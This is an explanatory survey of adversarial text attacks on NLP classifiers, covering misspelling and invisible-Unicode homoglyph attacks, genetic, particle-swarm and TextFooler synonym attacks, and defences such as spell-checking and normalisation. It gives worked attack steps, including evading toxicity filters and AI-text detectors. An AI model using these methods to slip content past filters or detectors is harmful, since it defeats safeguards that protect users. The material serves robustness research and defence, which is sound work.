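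They also asked 297 crowd workers to label original and attacked texts. The workers labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the attacked texts correctly, so the edits barely affected the workers' accuracy. When asked to mark anything suspicious, they found 30.1% of the edits and 38.0% of the mistakes already in the texts. Online reviews and comments often contain errors, which makes the edits harder to notice.

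These good results may not carry over to other settings. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which proposes a rival attack, calls TextBugger's success rate an overestimate and reports that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average in its tests. On a Twitter dataset, TextBugger also altered nearly 98% of the web addresses. A reader may still understand a message with a misspelled address, but the link no longer works, which defeats the purpose of many spam messages.

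### One letter at a time

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, set much tighter limits. Their attacker may swap, drop or add letters, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, but must leave a word's first and last letters in place, because psycholinguists had found that readers cope with scrambled words when these are intact. The attacker also may not change stopwords or words of fewer than four letters.

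With one edit allowed, this space is small enough to search completely. The attack tries every permitted edit until one changes the label. For two edits, it keeps the edit that lowered the model's confidence most and tries every second edit on the remaining words. The results on single-sentence film reviews were:

| Model's input | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words (LSTM) | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
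| Words and characters (LSTM) | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters (LSTM) | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

A single edit halved BERT's accuracy. People assigned the original sentiment to 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. This is stronger evidence than DeepWordBug's results that the model is at fault, because the attacker could change so little.

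The models that read characters or subwords lost more accuracy than the one that read whole words, although they should be better at recognising a misspelled word from its parts. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different inputs the attacker can try. A word-level model converts most misspellings of "beautiful" to the same unknown token. A subword or character model treats each one as a different input, so the attacker has many more chances to find one that causes an error.

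This also affects how well a defence works. Pruthi and colleagues placed a word-recognition model in front of the classifier to restore the original words. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so swapping inner letters makes no difference to it. When it can't identify a word, it can pass the misspelling on, consult a second recogniser trained on more text, or substitute a neutral word such as "a". They defined the system's sensitivity as

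E[ (number of distinct inputs that reach the classifier) / n ],

where n is the number of possible misspellings of a randomly chosen word and E averages over sentences. For subword models, the sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser passed unknown words on and 11.3% when it substituted "a".

The second recogniser had a word error rate of 6.9%, against 10.6% for the neutral word. But the neutral word protected BERT slightly better under a one-edit attack, raising its accuracy from 45.8% to 75.0%, while the second recogniser raised it to 73.0%. An ordinary spelling checker raised it to 67.0% and adversarial training only to 47.0%. In a paraphrase-detection test with no attack, however, the neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% because it overwrote correctly spelled names.

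### Edits that do not show on screen

A careful reader can see all these misspellings. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) instead exploited the difference between the text a computer stores and the text it displays. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has separate numbers for the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it. When they used the Cyrillic letter in "paypal", Google Translate gave the Russian word for "father".

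"Bad Characters: Imperceptible NLP Attacks" uses four classes of edit. Invisible characters take up no space on screen. Look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, replace a letter with one from another script. Reordering uses the control codes that let left-to-right and right-to-left scripts share a line, so that the stored order of the letters differs from the displayed order. Deletion adds characters followed by codes that erase them from the display. A model that processes the stored text receives all of these changes. Deletion is harder to use because copying text from the screen usually omits the erased characters.

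Spammers had used such tricks before. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which tested invisible characters against commercial text services, describes a 2018 phishing campaign that used these characters to get malicious links past Microsoft's filters.

Boucher and colleagues chose the edits with differential evolution, a search that needs only the model's output. It starts with 32 random candidates, each a list of numbers that records which edits to make and where. For each candidate, it adds a scaled difference between two other candidates to a third, then mixes the result with the current one to make a new candidate. It keeps the better of the two and repeats this for at most ten rounds.

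The tests covered translation, toxicity detection, sentiment analysis, name recognition, and judging how one sentence relates to another. With at most five edits, the attack lowered the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. On MNLI, it made a model based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, output the attacker's chosen label in up to 80.0% of attempts, and 79.6% when the attacker saw only the predicted label. About a third of these attempts would have succeeded without any edits, because the attacker targeted each of the three labels in turn, including the correct one. Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier or on the sentiment and name-recognition models, probably because the tokenisers discarded these characters.

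### How close this comes to an invisible change in an image

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that text normally lacks a proxy for human perception as good as the bound on pixel changes in images. Characters that display identically remove much of this difficulty, because a reader must give two texts that look the same the same label, whatever the task. An attacker therefore needs no check on grammar or meaning, and the TextAttack recipe for this attack imports four transformations and a search method but no constraints. Boucher and colleagues suggest comparing pictures of the two displayed texts pixel by pixel, which would apply the image constraint to text.

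How closely a look-alike matches the original character depends on the software that displays the text. Fonts draw look-alikes differently, and a font that lacks a character may show an empty box. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that some listed look-alikes for the digit 7 are easy to tell apart from it. Character changes also have no equivalent of the small step in an image attack, where ε limits both how visible the change is and how far the attacker can move the input. An attacker can add any number of invisible characters without the reader seeing a change, and Boucher and colleagues put 1,000 of them in the title of their paper.

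More importantly, a program can often undo these edits exactly. Deleting the invisible characters restores the original text, whereas nobody can recover a picture's exact pixels from its perturbed version. An attack that succeeds with these edits therefore exposes a fault in how the system prepares its input, and is weaker evidence about how the classifier handles language.

### Correcting and normalising the input

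Spelling correction removes many visible edits. Gao and colleagues put an automatic corrector in front of an LSTM whose normal accuracy was 88.45%. When the attack inserted one letter per attacked word, correction raised accuracy from 12.28% to 82.07%. When it deleted two letters per word, accuracy after correction was only 33.67%. TextBugger's success rates also fell sharply after correction, but the corrector fixed fewer than 10% of its word replacements, because replacements such as "silly" are correctly spelled. In both tests, the attackers had chosen their edits without the corrector in place. An attacker who could query the classifier and corrector together would look for misspellings that survive correction.

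Boucher and colleagues tried to defend against edits that don't show by turning the text into an image and reading it back with character-recognition software. This stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack on a translation model, and most look-alike attacks. It also lowered the model's score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread the text.

Normalisation takes less computation. Unicode defines standard forms that give equivalent characters a single encoding, such as an accented letter and the same letter followed by a separate accent. Under the rules described in *Data interference* (2025), look-alikes aren't equivalent, so the standard forms don't change a Cyrillic "a". The detector of AI-written text in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) first uses a table to replace look-alikes, then standardises punctuation, removes accents and invisible formatting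 characters, and collapses repeated spaces. This has to happen when the detector is in use, not during training, because normalising the training texts as well removed altered examples it could learn from. These steps suit English better than languages that need accents, and replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would damage genuine Russian.

### Recent models

Without normalisation, look-alikes still work on older architectures. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a RoBERTa detector that had caught every AI-written text in the sample. Replacing 5% of the characters let 13% of the texts through, and replacing 20% let 41% through. Replacing 30% had no further effect. The 2026 study of computer science problems found that current chatbots read many look-alikes as the intended characters, but it also found some that people read easily and Gemini did not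 recognise.

Large language models also tolerate ordinary typos well in classification tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo model families on text with typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. On XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, Qwen's accuracy barely changed at the 10% rate, and even OLMo, a mainly English model, lost less than 10 points at 70%. Accuracy fell more on mathematical word problems, where Qwen dropped from about 40% to 27% at the 70% typo rate.

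Some of this tolerance appears to come from training models to follow instructions. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) fed models unchanged text one character at a time instead of in the usual tokens. Versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 without instruction training could not reply coherently, and the models gained this ability when developers fine-tuned them on example responses.

The choice of tokeniser also affects robustness to misspellings. *TokSuite* found that tokenisers with many whole-word tokens were more vulnerable to typos than tokenisers with smaller units, which split a misspelled word much like the original. Pruthi and colleagues had found whole-word input the most robust, but they searched for the most damaging edit, whereas *TokSuite* measured common kinds of noise. Smaller units can help with an average typo while still giving an attacker more distinct inputs to try.

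The same distinction limits what the recent typo tests can show about attacks. A model that handles random typos may still fail when an attacker chooses them, as the LSTM did against DeepWordBug.

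## The genetic attack and particle swarm search

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) built an attack that only replaces correctly spelled words with other correctly spelled words, so a spelling corrector has nothing to fix. In one example, an LSTM labels a film review containing the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack changes "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The LSTM then labels the review positive with 59.8% confidence.

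### Choosing a replacement

The attacker sees the model's probabilities but not its gradients. To make one edit, the attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. It leaves out common articles and prepositions. It takes the word's eight nearest neighbours and drops any that are more than 0.5 away. A language model then ranks the remaining candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words, and the attack keeps the best four. It queries the victim model with each one and chooses the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

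The language model is meant to remove neighbours that suit a different sense of the word, such as "conspiracy" for the "plot" of a film. However, it only ranks the candidates and doesn't require a minimum score. If a word has four or fewer neighbours, the attack keeps them all, however badly they fit.

Alzantot and colleagues also capped the share of words changed at 20% for film reviews and 25% for the shorter sentences of SNLI. They counted an attack as a failure if its final text exceeded the cap.

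### One generation of the genetic algorithm

Suppose the review is "The plot was dull, the acting was terrible and we both left before the end". The model labels it negative and gives the wrong label, positive, a probability of 0.05. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) The attack starts by making several separately edited copies of the original, which form a population. Alzantot and colleagues used 60 texts, but four are enough to show the method. Each text's score is the probability the model assigns to the positive label.

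| Text | Replacement | Score | Chance of being drawn as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dull → dreary | 0.20 | 25% |
| B | plot → storyline | 0.10 | 12.5% |
| C | terrible → horrific | 0.30 | 37.5% |
| D | left → departed | 0.20 | 25% |

C has the highest score, but the model still labels it negative, so the search continues. The attack copies C unchanged into the next generation, which ensures that the best score never falls. To fill each of the other three places, it draws two parents at random, with

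chance of drawing text i = F_i / (F_A + F_B + F_C + F_D),

where F_i is the score of text i.

Suppose it draws C and A. Crossover takes each word of the review from one parent or the other with equal probability. The parents differ in only two of the fifteen words, so the child is equally likely to have both replacements, only "horrific", only "dreary", or neither, which is the original review. Suppose the child inherits both and its score is 0.42.

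Mutation then makes one more edit, following the steps for choosing a replacement. Suppose it picks "plot". Replacing it with "storyline" would give a score of 0.56 and "narrative" 0.47, so it chooses "storyline". The text is now "The storyline was dreary, the acting was horrific and we both left before the end". When the attack scores the new generation, the model labels this text positive, so the attack stops. Three of the fifteen words have changed, which is exactly 20%.

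Crossover combined two replacements that the attack had found separately, and mutation added a third. Crossover can also lose a useful replacement, but other members of the population may still have it.

The attack stops if it hasn't succeeded after 20 generations. By then it has made 60 edits to create the first population and 59 in each generation, each with up to four candidates to score, so the edits alone can take (60 + 20 × 59) × 4 = 4,960 queries. Many of the texts are repeats, and Morris and colleagues report that storing earlier results makes the genetic algorithm five times as fast.

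### What the genetic attack achieved

Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews, limited to 100 words each, and 500 sentence pairs from SNLI. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average, and on 70% of the SNLI pairs, changing 23%. The SNLI attack was harder because the attacker could edit only the second sentence, which averages nine words, so the limit on changed words usually allowed just two replacements. It also had to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse, and changing the label to neutral did not count as success.

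To test whether the population helped, the paper also made the same kind of edit repeatedly to a single text. This succeeded on only 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. The candidates and the cap were the same, so the difference must come from the search. But the population search also tries far more texts, so part of its gain may come from the extra queries rather than from crossover.

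For the human check, 20 volunteers labelled the sentiment of 100 attacked reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. Alzantot and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers agreed with the labels of unedited reviews, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches the edits caused. The volunteers also compared attacked reviews with their originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues describe as a small difference, although the scale's midpoint is 2.5.

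They did not run a human check on SNLI, where the correct label can depend on a single noun. In one successful attack, the first sentence describes protesters walking down a street with signs. The second sentence had people holding up "signs of protest", which the attack changed to "signals of protest". The model's answer went from entailment to contradiction. Contradiction is clearly wrong, but a reader might no longer choose entailment either.

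### Candidates from HowNet

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, replaced both the source of candidates and the search. Their candidates come from HowNet, a dictionary that describes each sense of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. One word can replace another if both are the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. The attack replaces only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and adjusts the new word's ending to fit the grammar.

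On single-sentence film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, HowNet supplied an average of 10.97 substitutes per word. The genetic attack's embedding and language model supplied 3.27, and WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms, supplied 3.08. The gap in possible edited texts widens with each word that can be replaced. Five words with three substitutes each give 4^5 − 1 = 1,023 edited texts, while five words with eleven each give 12^5 − 1 = 248,831.

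Words with the same sememes are often not synonyms. WordNet had no substitutes for "pie", but HowNet had more than 60, including "cheese", "ham" and "chocolate". Zang and colleagues consider many of them appropriate, and swapping one food for another rarely affects whether a review is positive. But such a swap could easily change the correct answer in SNLI, where a sentence about a woman eating pie does not entail that she is eating ham.

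### Particle swarm search

Particle swarm optimisation is a search method inspired by flocks of birds. It was designed for continuous spaces, where each candidate, or particle, has a position x and a velocity v. In every round, the particle updates both:

v ← ωv + c_1 r_1 (p − x) + c_2 r_2 (g − x)

x ← x + v

Here p is the best position this particle has reached, and g is the best that any particle has reached. The differences p − x and g − x point from the current position x to p and g, so the particle tends to move towards both. The inertia weight ω sets how much of its old velocity the particle keeps, c_1 and c_2 are constants, and r_1 and r_2 are random numbers.

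In a text attack, a position is a whole text, and its score is again the probability of the wrong label. But nobody can subtract "dull" from "dreary". Zang and colleagues therefore give each word its own velocity, which determines how likely that word is to change. For the word at position d,

v_d ← ωv_d + (1 − ω) [ I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d) ],

where I compares the current word with the word at the same place in a better text. The function sigmoid(v_d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v_d)) then converts the velocity to a probability between 0 and 1. This is the chance that the text adopts the better text's word.

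For this to work, I has to be positive when the two words differ. The published formula reverses the signs, giving 1 for matching words and −1 for different ones, which would make a text least likely to change the words that separate it from the better texts. TextAttack's reimplementation uses a positive value for different words and a negative one for matching words.

With the signs corrected, suppose a text contains "dull" while both its own best version and the population's best text contain "dreary". If the word's velocity is 0 and ω is 0.8, the new velocity is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 0.4, and the chance of adopting "dreary" is 60%. If only one of those two texts contains "dreary", the two comparisons cancel and the chance is 50%.

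Over the 20 rounds, ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so the comparisons eventually matter more than the old velocity. If the word in the example were still "dull" near the end, its velocity would become 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.68, and it would have an 84% chance of changing. The texts therefore vary widely at first and gather around the best ones later.

In each round, a text may move first towards its own best version and then towards the population's best text. Over the search, the probability of the first move falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while that of the second rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Mutation may then replace one word at random. The chance of mutation is 1 minus twice the share of words already changed, so it is 80% when a tenth of the words have changed and zero once half have.

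Particle swarm search keeps all 60 texts, including those with low scores, and combines each only with its own best version and the population's best text. The genetic algorithm instead drops low-scoring texts and combines randomly drawn parents.

### How much came from the candidates

Zang and colleagues tested combinations of candidates and search methods on 1,000 correctly classified texts from each dataset, discarding any result with more than 25% of its words changed. These are some of the success rates against BERT:

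| Candidates | Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and language model | Genetic | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| WordNet | Greedy | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| WordNet | Genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| WordNet | Particle swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| HowNet | Greedy | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
| HowNet | Particle swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

The first row is the original genetic attack and the last is the full attack by Zang and colleagues, whose success rate was 25 points higher on SST-2. Much of that gain came from changing the candidate substitutes. With WordNet substitutes, switching from the genetic algorithm to particle swarm search added only 2.5 points on SST-2 and 6.6 on SNLI. With particle swarm search, switching from WordNet to HowNet added 10.3 points on SST-2 and 16.3 on SNLI. The full attack also changed slightly fewer words than the original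 genetic attack on all three datasets.

More candidates can also mean more invalid ones, so Zang and colleagues had three crowd workers label each of 200 attacked SST-2 reviews and took the majority vote. The vote matched the original label for 90.0% of unedited reviews, compared with 72.0% of the particle swarm texts and 74.5% of the genetic attack's texts when the target was BERT. The difference between the two attacks was not statistically significant. HowNet's extra candidates therefore did not noticeably reduce validity, but both attacks often changed how people read the review. In one IMDB example, the genetic attack turned "One of the worst films" into "One of the biggest films".

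The 74.5% is well below the 92.3% that Alzantot and colleagues reported for the same attack. SST-2 reviews average only 17 words, so readers have less text from which to recover the original opinion after a misleading replacement. The two figures also come from different counts, one of individual answers and the other of majority votes.

Multiplying the success rate by the share of valid texts gives a rough estimate of how often an attack on BERT produced a valid adversarial example. On SST-2, the estimate is 66% for the particle swarm attack and 49% for the genetic attack. Zang and colleagues also loosened the genetic attack's limits, allowing 20 neighbours, a distance of 1 and ten candidates after the language model's ranking. Its success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but validity fell to 56.5%, so the estimate dropped slightly to 47%. Against an LSTM, the same change raised the estimate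 from 44% to 54%.

Neither group had much success using its attack for adversarial training. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 attacked reviews to the training data. The retrained model classified almost all of these correctly but was no more robust to new attacks. Zang and colleagues added 692, which lowered their attack's success rate against the LSTM from 93.8% by 2.93 points. Choosing only valid texts for training lowered it by 4.33 points. Both groups generated the attacked texts once, using the original model, whereas HotFlip's more successful training kept generating new ones as the model learned.

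### Crossover without a constraint check

Yoo and colleagues found that the original code for both attacks did not check whether the text produced by crossover or a particle swarm move met the constraints. Combining two texts that meet the constraints can easily produce one that violates them. Suppose two versions of the fifteen-word review each have three replacements, all in different places. A child inherits each of the six replacements with a probability of one half, so in 22 of 64 cases it has more than three and breaks the 20% cap.

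Some constraints still hold after crossover. Every word in the child comes from one of its parents, so a replacement that was close enough to the original word in the parent is still close enough in the child. But crossover can break constraints that depend on several words at once. The genetic attack used a language model to check each replacement beside one parent's words, but in the child it may stand beside the other's. Two edits that each shift the sentence's meaning a little may also shift it too far together.

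The flaw probably affected the published results less than this suggests, because both groups rejected final texts that exceeded the cap. Zang and colleagues also relied mainly on HowNet's word-by-word matching, and the TextAttack recipe for their attack has no constraint on sentence similarity. The flaw matters more when researchers add such a constraint to compare search methods, because the two population searches can then use texts that the other methods must reject.

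Yoo and colleagues corrected this before running their own comparison, in which the genetic algorithm generally did worse than beam search. Their version checks each child. If a child fails, it repeats the crossover up to 20 times, then uses one of the parents if none passes. TextAttack's genetic search does the same by default, but its recipe for reproducing the original genetic attack turns the check off. OpenAttack, another software library, also has a version of the attack without the check.

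## TextFooler: ranking words and replacing them with synonyms

The genetic attack can take thousands of queries because it keeps a population of edited texts, whereas TextFooler keeps only one. TextFooler finds the words that most affect the victim model's prediction and replaces those first. One film review that Jin and colleagues attacked describes "impossibly contrived situations" and characters "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and these three replacements changed the label an LSTM gave the review.

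### Ranking the words

The attack begins by deleting each word in turn and running the model on the remaining text. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the model gives to the correct label Y for text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the model still answers Y after the deletion, the importance of the word is the drop in that probability:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

If the deletion changes the answer to another label, Ȳ, the score also includes the rise in the probability of Ȳ:

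I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖w) − F_Ȳ(X)].

The second term doesn't affect the ranking when there are only two labels. A deletion that changes the label must push F_Y below 0.5, so it causes a larger drop than any deletion that leaves the label unchanged. With more labels, the second term can change the order. Suppose the model gives the correct topic of a news story a probability of 0.60. Deleting one word lowers this to 0.35 but leaves the label unchanged, for a score of 0.25. Deleting a second word lowers it only to 0.40, but raises another topic from 0.25 to 0.45 and changes the label. The second word scores 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 and ranks higher.

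The attack then removes stopwords from the ranked list, a step Jin and colleagues consider important for keeping the grammar intact. This also protects some of the meaning. The stopword list in TextAttack's version of the attack includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack cannot reverse a sentence's meaning by editing those words.

The code that Jin and colleagues released on GitHub differs slightly from this description. A user pointed out there that it replaces each word with a placeholder for an unknown word instead of deleting it. A reply in the thread reported no obvious difference between the two methods.

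The ranking accounts for most of the attack's effect. Jin and colleagues ran the attack on randomly chosen words, replacing the same share of words in the same way. BERT's accuracy on MR, a dataset of single-sentence film reviews, was 68.3% with random selection and 11.5% with the ranking. On AG News the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%, and on SNLI 59.2% and 4.0%.

### Choosing each replacement

TextFooler works down the list from the most important word. For each word, it does the following:

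1. It finds up to 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, measured by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). Neighbours below a minimum similarity don't qualify.
2. It drops neighbours that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses USE to compare the sentence before and after. It rejects the candidate unless the similarity is above a threshold, ε.
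4. It queries the victim model with every text that passes.
5. If any of these texts changes the label, it chooses the one most similar to the original text, and the attack ends.
6. If none does, it keeps the candidate that gives the correct label the lowest probability, then moves to the next word. If no candidate lowers the probability, it leaves the word alone.

The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the label. It processes each word only once, so it can't go back and try a different replacement for an earlier word.

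Steps 5 and 6 use different rules because an untargeted attack only needs the model to give a wrong answer, and raising the model's confidence in that answer doesn't help. When several candidates would succeed, the attack can therefore pick the one that changes the text least.

### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a classifier labels "A moving story with a superb cast and a clever ending" positive with a probability of 0.95. All the probabilities and similarities in this example are invented. Deleting each content word gives:

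| Deleted word | Probability of positive | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.40 | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 |
| clever | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| moving | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| story | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| cast | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ending | 0.96 | −0.01 |

The score for "superb" includes both terms because deleting the word changes the label to negative. "Ending" has a negative score because deleting it slightly raises the model's confidence. The attack scores the stopwords "a", "with" and "and" too, then discards them.

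The attack starts with "superb". Among its neighbours, "splendidly" is an adverb, so it fails the part-of-speech check. With ε set at 0.85, "grandiose" fails the sentence check with a similarity of 0.82. Three candidates remain:

| Replacement for "superb" | Similarity to the original | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| wondrous | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| sumptuous | 0.90 | 0.62 |

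None changes the label, so the attack keeps "sumptuous", which lowers the probability most. It then tries replacements for "clever" in the edited sentence, "A moving story with a sumptuous cast and a clever ending":

| Replacement for "clever" | Similarity to the edited sentence | Similarity to the original | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| smart | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| crafty | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
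| cunning | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Both "crafty" and "cunning" change the label. The attack selects "crafty" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original, although "cunning" would make the model more confident in the wrong label. The result is "A moving story with a sumptuous cast and a crafty ending", with two of eleven words changed. The attack has made 18 queries: one for the original, eleven for the deletions and six for the candidates.

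The final sentence has a similarity of 0.83 to the original, below the threshold of 0.85. It passed because the attack compared it with the sentence that already contained "sumptuous". The published pseudocode does the same, but the paper's text describes a comparison with the original.

### Results

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples from each dataset. These are the results for BERT, where the MNLI row covers test sentences from the same kinds of sources as the training data:

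| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News (topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
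| SNLI (entailment) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

In the two entailment tasks, the attacker can edit only the second sentence, so the lengths are for that sentence. On SNLI, changing one or two words was usually enough to change the model's prediction. Older models did worse than BERT on the film reviews. On IMDB, an LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3%, and a convolutional network's fell from 89.2% to zero.

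Fake news detection was the hardest task to attack. It was easy to make genuine articles look fake to the model, but much harder to make fake ones look genuine. The average therefore understates how well the attack worked on genuine articles and overstates how useful it would be to someone trying to get false stories past a filter.

Ranking takes one query per word plus one for the original text. For an average IMDB review, ranking uses about 216 of the 1,134 queries, and testing candidate synonyms uses the rest. The total grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

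Jin and colleagues also compared TextFooler with the genetic attack's published results. TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of IMDB reviews and 95.8% of SNLI pairs, while the genetic attack succeeded on 97.0% and 70.0%. The genetic attack had a stricter goal on SNLI and a cap on the share of words changed, so these figures don't establish that ranking words is a better search than a genetic algorithm.

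In Jin and colleagues' tests, most of the altered IMDB reviews that fooled BERT did not fool the LSTM, which labelled 85.1% of them correctly. On SNLI, another entailment model correctly labelled only 54.6% of the texts made to fool BERT. Part of this difference may come from invalid texts, in which an edit has changed the right answer. A second model that classifies such a text correctly will also depart from the original label, and the test counts this as an error.

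Training on the attacked texts gave BERT limited protection. Jin and colleagues added successful attacks on the training examples to the original data and trained BERT again. Its accuracy under a new attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues regenerated the attacks periodically while training an LSTM on film reviews. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 77.30% to 61.85%. Invalid texts may again be part of the reason, because this training teaches the model to keep the original label even when an edit has made that label wrong.

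### What the human judges found

For the human evaluation, Jin and colleagues sampled 100 attacks on the LSTM using MR sentences and 100 on BERT using SNLI sentences. The judges were native English speakers with university-level education who had passed a trial batch. They labelled a shuffled mix of original and attacked sentences, rated the grammar, and judged whether each attacked sentence was similar to its original. Two judges completed each task.

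| Measure | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Original and attacked sentences received the same label | 92% | 85% |
| Grammar of the originals (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the attacked sentences (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Similarity (0 = dissimilar, 0.5 = ambiguous, 1 = similar) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

By these figures, most of the attacked sentences were valid. But each dataset had only 100 sentences, so the margin of error on the shared labels is about five percentage points for MR and seven for SNLI. The MR sentences also came from the attack on the LSTM, which changed 14.9% of the words, slightly less than the attack on BERT.

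The similarity scores are harder to interpret. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. When they asked readers directly whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning, the average answer was below "agree".

The automatic scores do not settle the question either, because average USE similarity provides little information beyond the average share of words changed. Jin and colleagues found that the share of words changed accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity across the classification datasets and models, and 97% for the entailment tasks. They took this as evidence that both measures are useful.

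Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of error in their results. Some replacements fit a different sense of the word, such as "testify" for "shows" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. Others break the grammar, as when "motorcycle" replaces "biking" in "A man with headphones is biking". The third kind changes the content, like HowNet's swaps of one food for another, and matters mainly in entailment. If the first sentence says that a kid in a red hat is running, it entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", so replacing "kid" with "girl" changes the correct label to neutral.

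### Looser constraints than the paper describes

TextFooler requires a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the original word and its replacement. Jin and colleagues give this minimum as 0.7 in both the paper and its 2020 conference version. Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the genetic attack. TextAttack's recipe also uses 0.5, and according to a comment in its code, the released code and some experiments show that value rather than the paper's 0.7. TextFooler could therefore choose from more distant words than a reader of the paper would expect.

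The paper is also inconsistent about the sentence similarity check. It defines an adversarial example as a text whose similarity to the original is at least ε, and in its description of the method, the attack compares each candidate with the original. In the pseudocode, the attack instead compares each candidate with the text as edited so far, and uses the original only when choosing among candidates that change the label. TextAttack's recipe follows the pseudocode, with the option to compare against the original turned off.

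This allows the meaning to drift. The recipe measures sentence similarity by the angle θ between the two USE vectors. According to TextAttack, the original code set a minimum similarity of 0.5 but calculated similarity as 1 − θ, with θ in radians, when the correct formula is

similarity = 1 − θ/π.

The mistake made the check stricter. With the correct formula, a threshold of 0.5 would allow angles up to 90 degrees, but the original code allowed only angles up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. TextAttack reproduces this limit by using the correct formula with a threshold of 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.84.

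But the 29-degree limit applies to each edit separately, so the total change can exceed it. If every edit turned the vector by the full amount in the same direction, the text would be 57 degrees from the original after two edits and 86 degrees after three. Real edits are unlikely to align this closely, but only comparing each candidate with the original text would keep the total within the limit. Individual words don't have this problem, because TextFooler never replaces the same word twice.

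The recipe also narrows the sentence check by comparing only a window of 15 words around the latest edit, so in a long review it never measures the combined effect of replacements in distant sentences. It skips the check when the text is shorter than 15 words. This would exempt many MR reviews, which average 20 words, and most sentences in SNLI and MNLI.

Jin and colleagues reran the attack without the sentence check. On MR, BERT's accuracy after the attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the average similarity fell from 0.65 to 0.58. On SNLI, accuracy fell only from 4.0% to 3.6% and similarity from 0.45 to 0.44. They attributed the smaller change on SNLI to USE being less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. If their experiments used the same 15-word rule as TextAttack's recipe, which skips the check on short texts, a simpler explanation is that the check rarely applied to SNLI.

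When the check does operate, it removes some poor replacements. In one review, the attack replaced "expressive", describing animated faces, with "affective" when it used the check and "diction" when it did not.

The recipe's part-of-speech filter also has an exception that lets nouns and verbs replace each other, although the paper requires the same part of speech. This exception would allow the error that turned "biking" into "motorcycle". Jin and colleagues attribute the error to "biking" being both a noun and a verb.

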